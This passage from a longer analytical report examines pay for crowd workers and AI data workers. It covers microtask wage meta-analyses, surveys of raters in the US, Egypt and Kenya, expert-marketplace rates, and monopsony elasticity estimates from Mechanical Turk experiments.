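- Weighted by 1/s²: (0.25 × 3 + 0.01 × 12) / 0.26 = $3.35

The second method is meant to favour precise estimates, but it ignores the size of the sample. Meta-analyses normally use the standard error of the average, which gets smaller as the sample grows. With weights based on standard errors, the answer here would be $10.20. The method also favours low wages, because pay tends to vary less in dollars where everyone earns little. This is probably why it gave lower results throughout the meta-analysis:

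| Type of work and weighting | Unpaid time left out | Unpaid time included |
|---|---|---|
| Microtasks, by data points | $5.55 | $4.07 |
| Microtasks, by 1/s² | $4.97 | $3.78 |
| Freelancing, by data points | $20.88 | $4.87 |
| Freelancing, by 1/s² | $12.13 | Not calculated |

Pooled mean pay for microtasks was between $3.78 and $5.55 an hour. A few high earners raise these means, so the typical worker earned less.

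### What the pooled figures can bear

Hornuf and Vrankar write that their estimates of pay fall sharply when they account for unpaid work, and for freelancers the drop is from $20.88 to $4.87. Unpaid time alone probably does not explain a drop that large, because freelancers would have to do about 3.3 unpaid hours for every paid one. Two studies that Hornuf and Vrankar cite put the unpaid share of working time at 38% and 39%, which would lower $20.88 to about $13.

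The rest of the drop probably comes from comparing different people. The higher figure includes large samples of American freelancers, such as a study of the platform Upwork by Barzilay and Ben-David with average wages of up to $58.96. The lower figure rests on only eight average wages, and the studies that counted unpaid time include surveys in the Philippines, China, Ukraine and parts of Africa. Counting the time an American programmer spends looking for clients would not by itself reduce their pay to $4.87 an hour.

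The microtask figures are more comparable, since most come from Mechanical Turk and a few similar platforms. Including unpaid time lowers them by 27% with one weighting and 24% with the other, close to the one-quarter reduction in the ILO's survey. The difference is statistically significant only when the figures are weighted by data points. Even that test treats the average wages as independent, although some studies supplied more than one.

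Hornuf and Vrankar also assumed that a survey included unpaid time unless the paper stated otherwise. Pew's survey isn't among the 22 studies, but under this rule everyone who answered its question would count as having included unpaid time, even those who thought only of how fast they did tasks. If many respondents in the pooled surveys did the same, the wages that supposedly account for unpaid time are too high, and the real effect of unpaid work is larger than the meta-analysis suggests.

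Some of the sources overlap. Two of the studies use the ILO's 2017 survey, and two use the Crowd Workers logs. When several figures came from the same data, Hornuf and Vrankar used only the one with the most data points. This prevents double counting, but one study can still dominate an average. The microtask wages that leave out unpaid time have 34,045 data points in total, and if all of the roughly 22,000 from Litman and colleagues went into the average, they carried about two thirds of the weight. The group that includes unpaid time may have a different weakness, since one of its sources is a study by Ross and colleagues, who have said that their data are out of date and should no longer be used.

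Because so many studies leave out unpaid time, Hornuf and Vrankar suggest reducing the wages those studies report by 20% to 33%. This is equivalent to 15 to 30 unpaid minutes per paid hour, which fits the ILO's results. However, it does not match their explanation that most researchers assume a third to a half of working time is unpaid, which would call for a reduction of 33% to 50%. A correction of this kind is useful for rough comparisons between studies of microtasks, but it should not be applied to an individual worker, whose unpaid time could be far above or below the average.

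The data are also old. The wages date from 2009 to 2020, most of them from 2016, and Hornuf and Vrankar last updated their search in March 2022, before the newer surveys of people who prepare data for AI. Converting old wages to 2021 prices doesn't show what workers earned in 2021, because requesters may not have raised pay with inflation. Hornuf and Vrankar acknowledge this, and they found no significant trend in hourly wages over time.

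### Surveys compared with recordings

Surveys and recordings both show that microtasks paid a few dollars an hour. The ILO's 2017 median of $2.16 is very close to the $2 or so in Hara and colleagues' logs, but partly by chance, because the ILO figure covers five platforms and relatively few Americans. Survey figures are much higher than recorded ones when the platform and country are the same. The ILO's 2015 respondents on Mechanical Turk earned an average of $5.56 an hour in the United States and $2.95 in India, roughly twice the $3.01 and $1.41 that Hara and colleagues found when they matched logs to workers' locations.

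Differences in who took part probably explain some of this, since the ILO required 500 completed tasks and the Crowd Workers plugin was aimed at less experienced workers. The logs also lack bonuses and have doubtful times for returned tasks, which would make the recorded wages lower than the reported ones.

Reported hourly earnings also depend on workers' memory, especially of their hours. Mechanical Turk showed workers what they had earned but, as Hitlin points out, not how long they had worked. A worker who earned $100 in 25 hours made $4.00 an hour, but would appear to have made $5.00 if they remembered only 20 hours. The correct number of hours isn't always clear, either. Berg found that 40% of the Mechanical Turk workers with another job did crowd work during that job's working hours. Someone who does tasks between phone calls all morning might count three hours or forty minutes.

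Such errors can also create false patterns. In the ILO's 2017 regressions, each extra hour of crowd work per week went with about 1.3% lower hourly pay. This may well be because people who work longer have to accept worse tasks. But anyone who overstates their hours will also seem to work more and earn less per hour, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

These problems would have to cause very large errors to change the general agreement. If a worker earned $3 an hour, reporting half the true hours would raise the figure to $6, and reporting one and a half times the true hours would lower it to $2. Both are below the US minimum wage. For a more exact comparison, Hornuf and Vrankar propose recording workers' wages with a plugin and then asking the same workers what they earn. Because the workers would be the same, any difference would come from how the wages were measured.

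## Pay of data workers for AI since 2023

Hornuf and Vrankar's pooled wage data end in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. AI companies now pay people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, look for requests that make a model fail, and write marking schemes for its work. Some data workers earn about a dollar an hour, while recruiters have offered others $400.

The main published figures on this pay come from surveys, interviews, job listings and company statements, not from company payrolls or random samples of workers. Surveys are the best of these because researchers ask many people the same questions about pay and hours, but workers choose whether to answer. Researchers can learn from interviews how workers lose paid time, but not how many do. Job listings show what a firm offers, which may not be what workers earn. Company statements are the weakest evidence because a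 company can pick a flattering figure without explaining where it came from. For example, few of the Clickworker users in the ILO's survey earned the average that the platform advertised.

### Raters and annotators in the United States

The main source for the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by TechEquity, an advocacy group, and AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 firms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

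Their median wage was $15 an hour and their median working week had 29 paid hours. That comes to $435 a week, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply by 52 to get $22,620 a year. (This is only a rough guide. It combines two separate medians and assumes that nobody has a week without work.)

Most respondents (85%) had to be on call when there were no tasks, and only 30% said they received pay for that time. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. For someone with the median wage and hours, unpaid waiting would have these effects:

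- No unpaid waiting: $435 / 29 = $15.00 an hour
- Three unpaid hours: $435 / 32 = $13.59 an hour
- Eight unpaid hours: $435 / 37 = $11.76 an hour

It isn't clear how many people lost this much, because the study doesn't show how long the unpaid group waited. If the percentages cover the same respondents, at least 36% waited three hours or more without pay, since 66% waited that long and only 30% were paid for waiting. The same subtraction doesn't establish that anyone waited more than eight hours without pay, because everyone who waited that long could have been among the 30%, though this is unlikely. The $11.76 is therefore an illustration, not the measured wage of any group.

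Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective hourly pay with waiting time included. Of these, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they earn too little are presumably more likely to make this calculation.

Pay also depended on employment status:

| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
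| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

The contractors' median comes from 21 people, and their hourly rate covered less of their time. Among contractors, 56% said they got no pay for training, compared with 25% of part-time and 10% of full-time employees. (The study applies the 25% to employees in general, but its overall figure of 26% only adds up if the 25% refers to part-timers.) Qualifying tests were unpaid for 53% of all respondents. Employers provided health insurance to only 23% of respondents.

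An hourly wage can also work like a piece rate. About 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker gave the example of a video that takes ten minutes to review but is estimated at five, so the worker is paid for five. At the $14 an hour that another Telus worker reported, a worker would earn $1.17 for those ten minutes, or $7.00 an hour.

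A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described a harsher rule, under which workers had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed. At $30 an hour, someone who spent two hours on each of three tasks and failed one would earn $120 for six hours' work, or $20 an hour. These are single accounts, so they don't show how common such rules are.

Suspensions also cost workers money. Vendors often use automated systems to flag people who miss their targets. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. The Outlier worker lost three months of work this way before a manager stepped in. Time without work reduces annual income below the figure calculated for 52 weeks of work. It lowers the effective hourly wage only if the person spends that time looking for tasks or writing to support staff.

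The sample is probably not typical of data workers. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, stated that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power", which would appeal most to people with complaints. But the survey missed people who had already quit, who may have earned the least. Nobody can correct for either bias, because public data do not even show how many data workers there are.

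The $15 median fits what the union reports about one large group, the raters who assess Google's search results. They earned as little as $10 an hour until 2023, when they got an immediate rise to $14 and a promise of $15 by the end of the year.

### Platform workers in Egypt

*Data Work in Egypt* reports far lower pay. The research group DiPLab posted its survey as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker in 2024 and got 639 complete responses. On average, respondents earned $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month, and spent 12.3 hours a week on platforms.

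These averages roughly agree. A week of 12.3 hours makes about 53 hours a month, and dividing the average monthly pay by that gives $1.10 an hour. The small difference could arise because not everyone answered every question, or because DiPLab averaged each worker's own hourly rate. The survey asked about time spent on platforms, so the hours probably include some time spent looking for tasks as well as doing paid ones.

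Nearly half of respondents (49%) had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and about 4% had earned more than $300. The median was therefore probably not far above $30, or around half the mean.

Earnings were also unstable. DiPLab grouped workers by how much their pay varied over three months. In the largest group, which had the most variation, the standard deviation of each worker's monthly pay was greater than the average. However, DiPLab counted a month with no reported earnings as zero, which makes pay look more volatile than it was if some people didn't answer.

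One person who did tasks for UHRS, a Microsoft platform, said that Clickworker held the pay for 39 days before it went to PayPal, and that it reached the worker's card only at the start of the following month. The card cost 120 Egyptian pounds (about $2.50) to set up, which is 4% of the average monthly earnings but over 8% for someone who earns $30 a month. Among the respondents, 120 had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive their money.

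*Data Work in Egypt* contrasts its $1.22 with the ILO's 2017 average of $4.43, which it wrongly describes as the rate in developing countries. The $4.43 covers workers in all countries and counts only paid time. A closer comparison is the ILO's average for Africa, $1.33, which includes unpaid time. The ILO's African respondents came from several countries, so this comparison doesn't show how Egyptian pay changed, but it gives no reason to think that pay collapsed.

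Some of this pay was for subscribing to channels and liking social media posts. This is not AI work in the usual sense, but DiPLab counts it as data work because recommendation systems learn from the results.

### Outsourced work in Kenya and elsewhere

The best-known figure for an outsourcing firm is from Time magazine. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Time reported in 2023 that some of Sama's Kenyan staff took home as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. That was the lowest pay on one project, which ended in early 2022. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* gives a broader figure of less than $2 an hour for data workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa, but that figure covers both firms like Sama and platforms like Mechanical Turk.

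*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* gives more recent figures for Kenya, from a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers about their usual monthly pay before tax.

| Monthly pay | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than $50 | 15 |
| $50–100 | 12 |
| $100–200 | 35 |
| $200–300 | 42 |
| $300–400 | 17 |
| $400–500 | 12 |
| More than $500 | 1 |

Median pay falls near the bottom of the $200–300 monthly band. About half of the respondents worked between 40 and 60 hours a week, and most of the rest worked less. The researchers asked for ranges, not exact amounts, so the hourly wage is uncertain. Someone in the $200–300 band who works 40 to 60 hours a week could earn from $0.77 an hour ($200 a month for 60-hour weeks) to $1.73 an hour ($300 a month for 40-hour weeks).

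The Egyptian average of $1.22 is in the middle of that range. The typical Kenyan respondent earned several times as much per month as the average Egyptian one, apparently because they worked many more hours, not because their hourly pay was higher.

Sixty respondents saw graphic content every day. The researchers found no consistent link between exposure to it and pay, even when they compared people with similar hours and experience. Women reported lower pay than men, but they also worked shorter hours and had fewer years of experience.

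It is hard to tell who paid these workers. More than half (79) said they had worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI. The question was meant to exclude work through contractors, but some respondents may have named the client whose data they handled, as Sama's staff could easily have done, so the results can't show whether outsourcing firms pay better than platforms. The researchers recruited through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so people with no connection to it had little chance of taking part.

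The same paper cites interviews with annotators in India and Madagascar that documented close surveillance and rising productivity demands. When annotators work fixed shifts, a higher target gets the firm more labels for the same pay. It lowers their hourly wage only if they have to stay late to meet it.

### What expert marketplaces advertise

The highest advertised rates are for professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists, and up to $120 for software engineers.

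Most expert work pays less than that. The job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks listings from many platforms, and on December 4, 2026 it had 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. It calculates each platform's median advertised rate in each field:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
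| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Even the best-paying platform for law had a median of $141 an hour, about a third of the $400 reported in headlines. Pay differs between platforms partly because they hire in different countries, but the gap is also wide for roles open to people in the United States. For law, medicine and finance combined, the median for those roles was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

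The clearest comparison of general and expert rates comes from Prolific. It told lawyers that clients tended to pay up to $150 an hour for their skills, six times the maximum of $25 it advertised for general AI trainers in its *AI Training Specialist* listing. The gap between the highest- and lowest-paying platforms for lawyers was slightly larger, at about seven times, so a lawyer's choice of platform can affect pay as much as having a law degree.

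Professional qualifications do not guarantee professional rates. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company recruited biology experts and then gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who blurred images and checked Urdu and English text for Invisible Technologies. The job paid by commission, so her income depended on how many tasks she could get and finish.

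Median advertised rates have the same weakness as the average over requesters on Mechanical Turk, because each listing counts once whether it leads to one hour of work or 100,000. If well-paid listings hire few people and badly paid ones hire many, most workers earn much less than the median listing offers.

### What experts receive

Figures about Mercor give a rough idea of how much paid work its contractors get. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports that the company's average rate in October 2026 was $110 an hour but doesn't specify whether this is an average over listings, people or hours. According to Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day. Mercor has said that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

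If all three figures describe the same period, then:

- Weekly payments: 7 × $2 million = $14 million
- Average per worker: $14 million / 30,000 = $467 a week
- Paid hours at $110: $467 / $110 = 4.2 hours a week

The figures may be months apart, and "more than $2 million" could be well above $2 million. But even if daily payments were twice as high, contractors would average only about 8.5 hours a week at $110 an hour. Probably some contractors get a few hours of highly paid work, while others work longer for much less than $110 an hour. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another data contractor earned in a week.

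Much of the detail about working on these projects comes from Josh Dzieza, who spoke with more than 30 workers for an investigation in The Verge. Most of them used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Some had a good experience at first. A former journalist called Katya, who had answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs from $45 an hour, enjoyed her first Mercor project and thought the pay was very good. The company paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

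Unpaid time at the start of a project lowers hourly pay more when the project is short. Someone who spends two unpaid hours on the interview and paperwork, then works two eight-hour days at $45 an hour, would earn $720 for 18 hours, or $40 an hour. On a three-month project, the same two hours would barely change the hourly pay.

Workers also spent time waiting. For five weeks, managers told one screenwriter that a project was about to start. On Katya's second project, supervisors announced new tasks about half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to do as many as possible before they ran out. She began interrupting meals to work whenever she got a notification. Someone waiting five weeks for a project to start can do other things, so those weeks don't all count as work. An evening spent near the computer in case tasks appear is harder to classify, and a timesheet wouldn't include it.

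Pay could also fall from one project to the next. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. Dzieza also describes a cut on a project for Meta, on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early, citing "scope changes", then invited the workers to a new one with the same tasks for $16 an hour, 24% less. Wilkins's *Short Changed* also reports that Mercor scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. One worker who resented the cut said they needed the guaranteed income.

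Other cuts leave the hourly rate unchanged but reduce the time workers can bill. A retail expert had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. If a task still takes someone eight hours and they can bill for only three and a half, a rate of $50 an hour works out to $21.88. She dealt with the shorter limits by asking chatbots for help, which the rules forbade. A television writer turned off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid whenever he went over the target time. Because he hid those hours to avoid losing the job, Mercor's records would overstate his hourly wage.

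A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism, that contractors must install the tracking software so that the company can make sure they aren't cutting corners, and that it had caught some using AI to rate AI answers. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has said that treating excellent people "incredibly well" matters most in this market. Workers who joined early told Dzieza that Mercor paid better than other firms and that they could take questions to a human supervisor. His interviews suggest that conditions later got worse, but people who are unhappy with a company are often more willing to talk to a journalist.

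Dzieza also found that workers who are fast, lucky and have the right expertise can make decent money. This fits the other evidence better than either the $400 listings or the worst accounts do alone. Some experts do earn high hourly rates, but few sources show how many hours they get at those rates or how long the work lasts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) likewise describes rates of $150 an hour and more alongside very insecure work.

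### Automation and demand for data work

AI models now generate some of the data used to train other models. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, they generated about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) used in the first stage of training Microsoft's Phi-4. But developers usually take most of the text for this stage from the internet rather than from paid data workers, so the generated text may not have replaced much paid work.

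Language models can also do the labelling, as they did for the AgentForesight paper. But automation does not explain all of the fall in crowd workers' share of annotation in published language research, because researchers also turned to other human labellers.

Demand for experts has grown. They now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. Dzieza attributes the wider growth mainly to a change in training methods. Chatbots trained on general workers' ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code works and a model can learn from the result. To get something similar for law or finance, AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good answers, so automated checking increased the demand for experts.

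It is less clear what has happened to general work. It still exists, since thousands of people were tagging videos for Meta in late 2025, and 120 of the 134 Kenyan respondents labelled data. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States, although that title could cover both general and expert work. Among the American data workers in the 2025 survey, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, but this is only a prediction.

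None of these figures separates the effect of automation from changes in clients, prices and training methods. Falling demand for general labelling could explain the pay cut on the Instagram project, but the cut could also have happened with steady demand if Mercor had found that enough people would do the same work for $16.

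## Employers' power to set pay

When Mercor ended its $21 contracts and offered the same work at $16, at least some people were willing to take it. Perhaps $16 had become the going rate, or perhaps Mercor had monopsony power, an employer's ability to pay less without losing most of its workers. The word comes from the Greek for "single buyer", but economists now also use it for employers with many competitors.

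Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure an employer's power to set pay by the labour supply elasticity it faces. This is the percentage change in the labour it attracts when it raises pay by 1% while other employers' pay stays the same. In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity is infinite, because an employer that pays slightly less than the others loses all its workers. With an elasticity of 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers. Caldwell and colleagues count an elasticity below about 10 as meaningful power.

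### The basic rule for pay

Suppose the firm with the receipts gains v cents from each one typed out, pays w cents for it, and gets L(w) receipts at that price. Its profit is

(v − w) × L(w)

If the firm raises w slightly, it gets some extra receipts and gains v − w on each. But it also pays more for all the receipts it would have got anyway. At the most profitable price the gain and the cost are equal:

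(v − w) × L′(w) = L(w)

Here L′(w) is the number of extra receipts per extra cent of pay. The elasticity e is L′(w) × w / L(w), so multiplying both sides by w / L(w) gives (v − w) × e = w, and therefore

w = v × e / (1 + e)

If each receipt is worth 12 cents to the firm:

- With e = 5, the best price is 12 × 5/6 = 10 cents, or 83% of the value
- With e = 0.1, it is 12 × 0.1/1.1 = 1.1 cents, or 9% of the value

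The markdown is the difference between value and pay. When e is 0.1, if the firm paid 10 cents per receipt instead of 1.1 cents, it would get only about 25% more receipts, and its gain on each receipt would fall from 10.9 cents to 2 cents.

A low elasticity also makes hurrying very expensive. In the earlier deadline example, raising the price from 10 to 11 cents brought in 900 receipts an hour instead of 600, which implies an elasticity of over 4. With an elasticity of 0.1, the extra cent would bring in only about six more receipts an hour. To finish within 12 hours, the firm would have to pay $2.67 per receipt, if the elasticity stayed the same over such a wide price range.

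### How long tasks stayed posted

The best-known estimate for crowd work comes from Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*. They used software to copy Mechanical Turk's public listings and added similar data that Ipeirotis had collected. They analysed 644,873 batches of tasks posted between January 2014 and August 2017, when Amazon blocked the software.

The listings don't show how many workers accepted a task, so the researchers used how long each batch stayed on the site instead. If workers come across tasks at a steady rate, doubling the share who accept should halve the time a batch stays up.

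In the raw data, better-paid batches stayed up longer, not shorter. This is probably because they differed in other ways, such as being harder. To compare like with like, Dube and colleagues used a method called double machine learning:

1. They split the batches into two halves. On one half, they trained a model to predict a batch's reward from its wording, size, time limit, required qualifications and other features, and another model to predict how long it stayed posted.
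2. They applied both models to the other half and calculated how far each real reward and posting time was from its prediction.
3. They measured how the two differences were related, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

The method tests whether batches that pay more than expected for their type also disappear sooner than expected. They did, but only slightly. The elasticity was about 0.08, which means a batch that normally takes ten hours would finish about nine minutes sooner if it paid 20% more.

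How long a batch stays posted is only a rough measure of how readily workers accept it, because a batch also disappears if the requester cancels it or it expires unfinished. The software checked the site every 30 minutes at first and every ten minutes later, so it missed batches that were posted and filled between checks. If those batches tended to be well paid, the estimate is too low.

The features used for prediction may be a bigger problem. The paper's appendix lists among them the average number of tasks workers completed per hour in each batch. Higher pay makes a posting finish sooner by raising this rate. A model that includes the rate will therefore attribute some of the reward's effect to speed, which would also push the estimate towards zero.

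The estimates for single periods also changed between versions. For the 2017 listings, the March 2018 paper reports an elasticity of 0.08, while slides that Dube and colleagues presented that July report 0.20 for the same number of batches. Still, every estimate by this method in the two versions is 0.2 or lower.

### Pay experiments put to a new use

Dube and colleagues also looked for experiments in which requesters assigned pay at random, which avoids most of these problems. They considered 18 studies and used five. In many of the others, requesters posted batches at different pay rates one after another, so the workers or the time of day could have differed along with the pay.

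Three of the five measure how pay affects recruitment, the number of people who start a task. The researchers first posted a low-paid task and asked workers whether they wanted to hear about more work. They randomly divided those who said yes into groups, then posted the same new task for each group at a different rate of pay. Workers could see only their own group's version, which looked like any other listing.

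The other two measure retention. Workers who had already done a small task got an offer to do more of the same at a randomly chosen pay rate.

| Task | Pay offered | Workers | What it measures | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pictures | 50 cents or $1.50 | 600 | Recruitment | 0.05 |
| Judging product reviews | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 1,800 | Recruitment | 0.07 |
| Listing uses for a brick | Nothing, 5 or 25 cents | 338 | Recruitment | 0.12 |
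| Transcribing text in Tagalog | 10 to 25 cents | 328 | Retention | 0.23 |
| Checking pages of the 1850 US census | 5 to 15 cents | 5,184 | Retention | 0.05 |

For the product reviews, 357 of 600 people accepted at three cents and 371 of 600 at five. Together, the three recruitment experiments give an elasticity of 0.06, only just distinguishable from zero. Dube and colleagues put the average of all five estimates at 0.14, giving more weight to the more precise results. Their summary for VoxEU gives 0.13, and weighting the table's figures by their published margins of error gives 0.12. In the version published in 2020, they describe the elasticities as around 0.1.

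Most of the original experimenters hadn't noticed that they had measured labour supply to a single employer. Ho and colleagues ran the picture comparison as one of their tests of bonuses. The researchers behind the Tagalog task wanted to measure labour supply, but they thought of it as supply to the whole market. Only the census experiment, reported in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2020), was designed with an employer's power in mind. Later researchers could therefore use data from employer-side studies to answer at least one question about workers' position, although a labour supply elasticity doesn't show what anyone earned per hour.

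The experiments probably understate how strongly higher pay attracts workers. Everyone in them had already accepted a low-paid task, and those in the recruitment experiments had also asked for more work, so people who ignore low-paid tasks were missing. Only the chosen workers could see each offer, so they could not bring in others by posting about a well-paid task on a forum. The experiments also measured whether people accepted, not how much work they did.

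The sums were also very small. In the brick experiment, 52% of people did the task for nothing, so curiosity or habit must have mattered more than money. A worker may not care whether one short task pays four cents or five, but over 500 receipts the extra cent adds up to $5. Small stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the picture comparison offered up to $1.50, and the estimates from posting times were about as low for expensive tasks as for cheap ones.

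### From the elasticity to a share of workers' productivity

Dube and colleagues conclude that workers received less than 20% of their productivity, meaning the value of their output to the requester. They base this on a model in which a requester needs people both to start a batch and to keep going. The requester pays w₁ to attract workers and w₂ to keep them, and chooses both to maximise

(v − w₁ − w₂) × (share who start at w₁) × (share who continue at w₂)

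Call the recruitment elasticity a and the retention elasticity b. The same reasoning as before gives w₁ = a × (v − w₁ − w₂) and w₂ = b × (v − w₁ − w₂). Adding these together gives

total pay / value = (a + b) / (1 + a + b)

The elasticities add up because higher pay gets more people to start and more of them to continue. If the elasticity is 0.06 for starting and 0.14 for continuing, paying 10% more raises the number of people who start by about 0.6% and the share who continue by about 1.4%, for roughly 2% more work.

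The paper doesn't show which estimates went into the 20% figure, but the average of the two retention results is about 0.14, and 0.20/1.20 is 17%. The result depends a lot on which retention experiment is used, since the census task alone would give 10% and the Tagalog task alone 22%. The figure in the July slides is "less than 12%", which is about what the simple one-price rule gives for an elasticity of 0.13.

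All these percentages assume that requesters fully use their power to set pay. Dube and colleagues state this condition in the paper and on VoxEU, but it is easy to leave out when repeating the number. The elasticity shows how little a requester could pay and still get most of the work done, but nobody measured what the work was worth to the requester.

The condition is doubtful. If ten cents is 17% of what a typed receipt is worth to the firm, the receipt is worth about 60 cents. But an office assistant on $15 an hour who takes 40 seconds per receipt would cost the firm 17 cents. A firm with that option would not value another receipt at more than 17 cents, so ten cents must be at least 60% of its value. The 20% figure is more plausible for work with no cheap substitute, such as a survey that needs a thousand strangers.

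Requesters also had little to lose by paying more than the rule recommends. In the 12-cent example with an elasticity of 0.1, a firm that pays 2 cents instead of 1.1 cents nearly doubles its workers' pay and loses less than 3% of its profit. A requester who picks a round number or wants to treat people decently might never notice the loss.

Dube, Manning and Naidu found that hourly wages for ordinary jobs cluster at round numbers in administrative records. They attribute this to employers who don't set pay exactly at the most profitable level. Oddly, the Mechanical Turk paper cites calculations in an earlier version of that research as a reason to think requesters do fully use their power to set pay.

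The July slides give more direct evidence in a chart that plots pay against elasticity for six types of task, under a heading that says employers are using their power. The chart has only six points, and it measures pay as the reward divided by the time allowed, although the time allowed was a poor guide to how long a task took.

The rule also leaves out quality. Caldwell and colleagues show that when workers put in more effort for higher pay, the employer's best wage can be above or below the one the simple rule gives, depending on which workers it attracts and whether it can screen them. Bonuses improved proofreading in Ho and colleagues' experiments, so some requesters had a reason to pay more than they needed to fill the task.

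Part of the gap between the value of the work and the worker's pay went to Amazon as a fee. If a requester will spend at most 17 cents per dollar of value, and Amazon charges 20% on top of the worker's reward, the worker gets about 14 cents and Amazon gets about 3.

### Experiments that found less power

Other experiments on Mechanical Turk found that workers responded much more to pay. In *What Labor Supply Elasticities Do Employers Face?*, Pörtner and Hassairi (2018) randomly varied the pay for two types of job by large amounts and recorded how much work people did. They estimated elasticities close to one and found no evidence of the strong employer power that earlier research had suggested. Their elasticities were significantly larger when they counted the total amount of work than when they used the earlier studies' method of analysing individual workers.

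The design may explain much of the difference. An early draft, Pörtner and Hassairi (2015), *Labor Supply Elasticities in a Low Friction Labor Market*, describes two such jobs, tagging images and writing supportive letters to prisoners. The highest rate for each was ten times the lowest. The jobs appeared in the public list, the researchers counted everyone who clicked to look, and workers could do many tasks at the same rate. This is closer to how a requester with 10,000 receipts hires people than a single yes-or-no offer is. (Each new visitor also got 25 cents, which may have made some feel obliged to work.)

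An elasticity of one is still low. Under the basic rule, it would let an employer pay half of what the work is worth. Pörtner and Hassairi's result therefore implies that requesters had less power than other estimates suggest, but it does not show that the market was competitive.

Workers seem to respond more strongly to pay cuts than to pay rises. In *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes* (Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler, 2023), 1,168 workers transcribed pictures of German text for 15 cents per picture. After six pictures, the rate rose to 18 cents for some workers, fell to 12 cents for others and stayed the same for the rest. The cut made workers 18 percentage points more likely to quit at once, while the rise made them 8.5 points less likely to.

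These are large responses to a 20% change in pay. The 18-point fall in the share who stayed implies an elasticity of about 0.9 if nobody in the unchanged group quit, and a higher one if some did. By the same reasoning, the pay rise implies an elasticity of at least 0.4. Both are higher than all five experimental estimates in the table. Dube and colleagues left out an earlier version of this experiment because it paid by the piece and didn't hide the offers from other workers, although their two retention experiments didn't hide them either.

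People who have just had their pay cut may be annoyed as well as worse off, so this experiment is better evidence about changing pay during a job than about setting it at the start. The evidence as a whole supports considerable employer power on Mechanical Turk, but not 0.1 as a settled figure for all work there.

### One requester or the whole market

These elasticities measure how workers respond when one requester changes its pay and the others don't. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2021), in *Gender Differences in Labor Supply*, distinguish this response from labour supply to a whole market and explain that the markdown depends on how readily workers switch between firms.

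The supply of labour to one employer should be more elastic than the supply to the whole market, because workers can switch employers. If one requester cuts its pay for receipt tasks by 10%, a worker can do another requester's receipts, switch to a different type of task, or stop working. If every requester cuts pay by 10%, the only alternatives to accepting the cut are to stop working or move to another platform. An elasticity of 0.1 for one requester is therefore surprisingly low, since workers on Mechanical Turk could easily switch to thousands of others.

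Caldwell and colleagues' review describes experiments in which Uber drivers could earn 10% to 50% more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for Uber's competitor Lyft responded significantly more to the higher pay.

The difference also limits how far the estimates apply to pay rules. They show what one requester would gain by paying more, but a rule that raised pay everywhere would do little to change how workers choose between requesters. Later trials of pay floors directly test some of the effects of such a rule.

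### Where the power comes from

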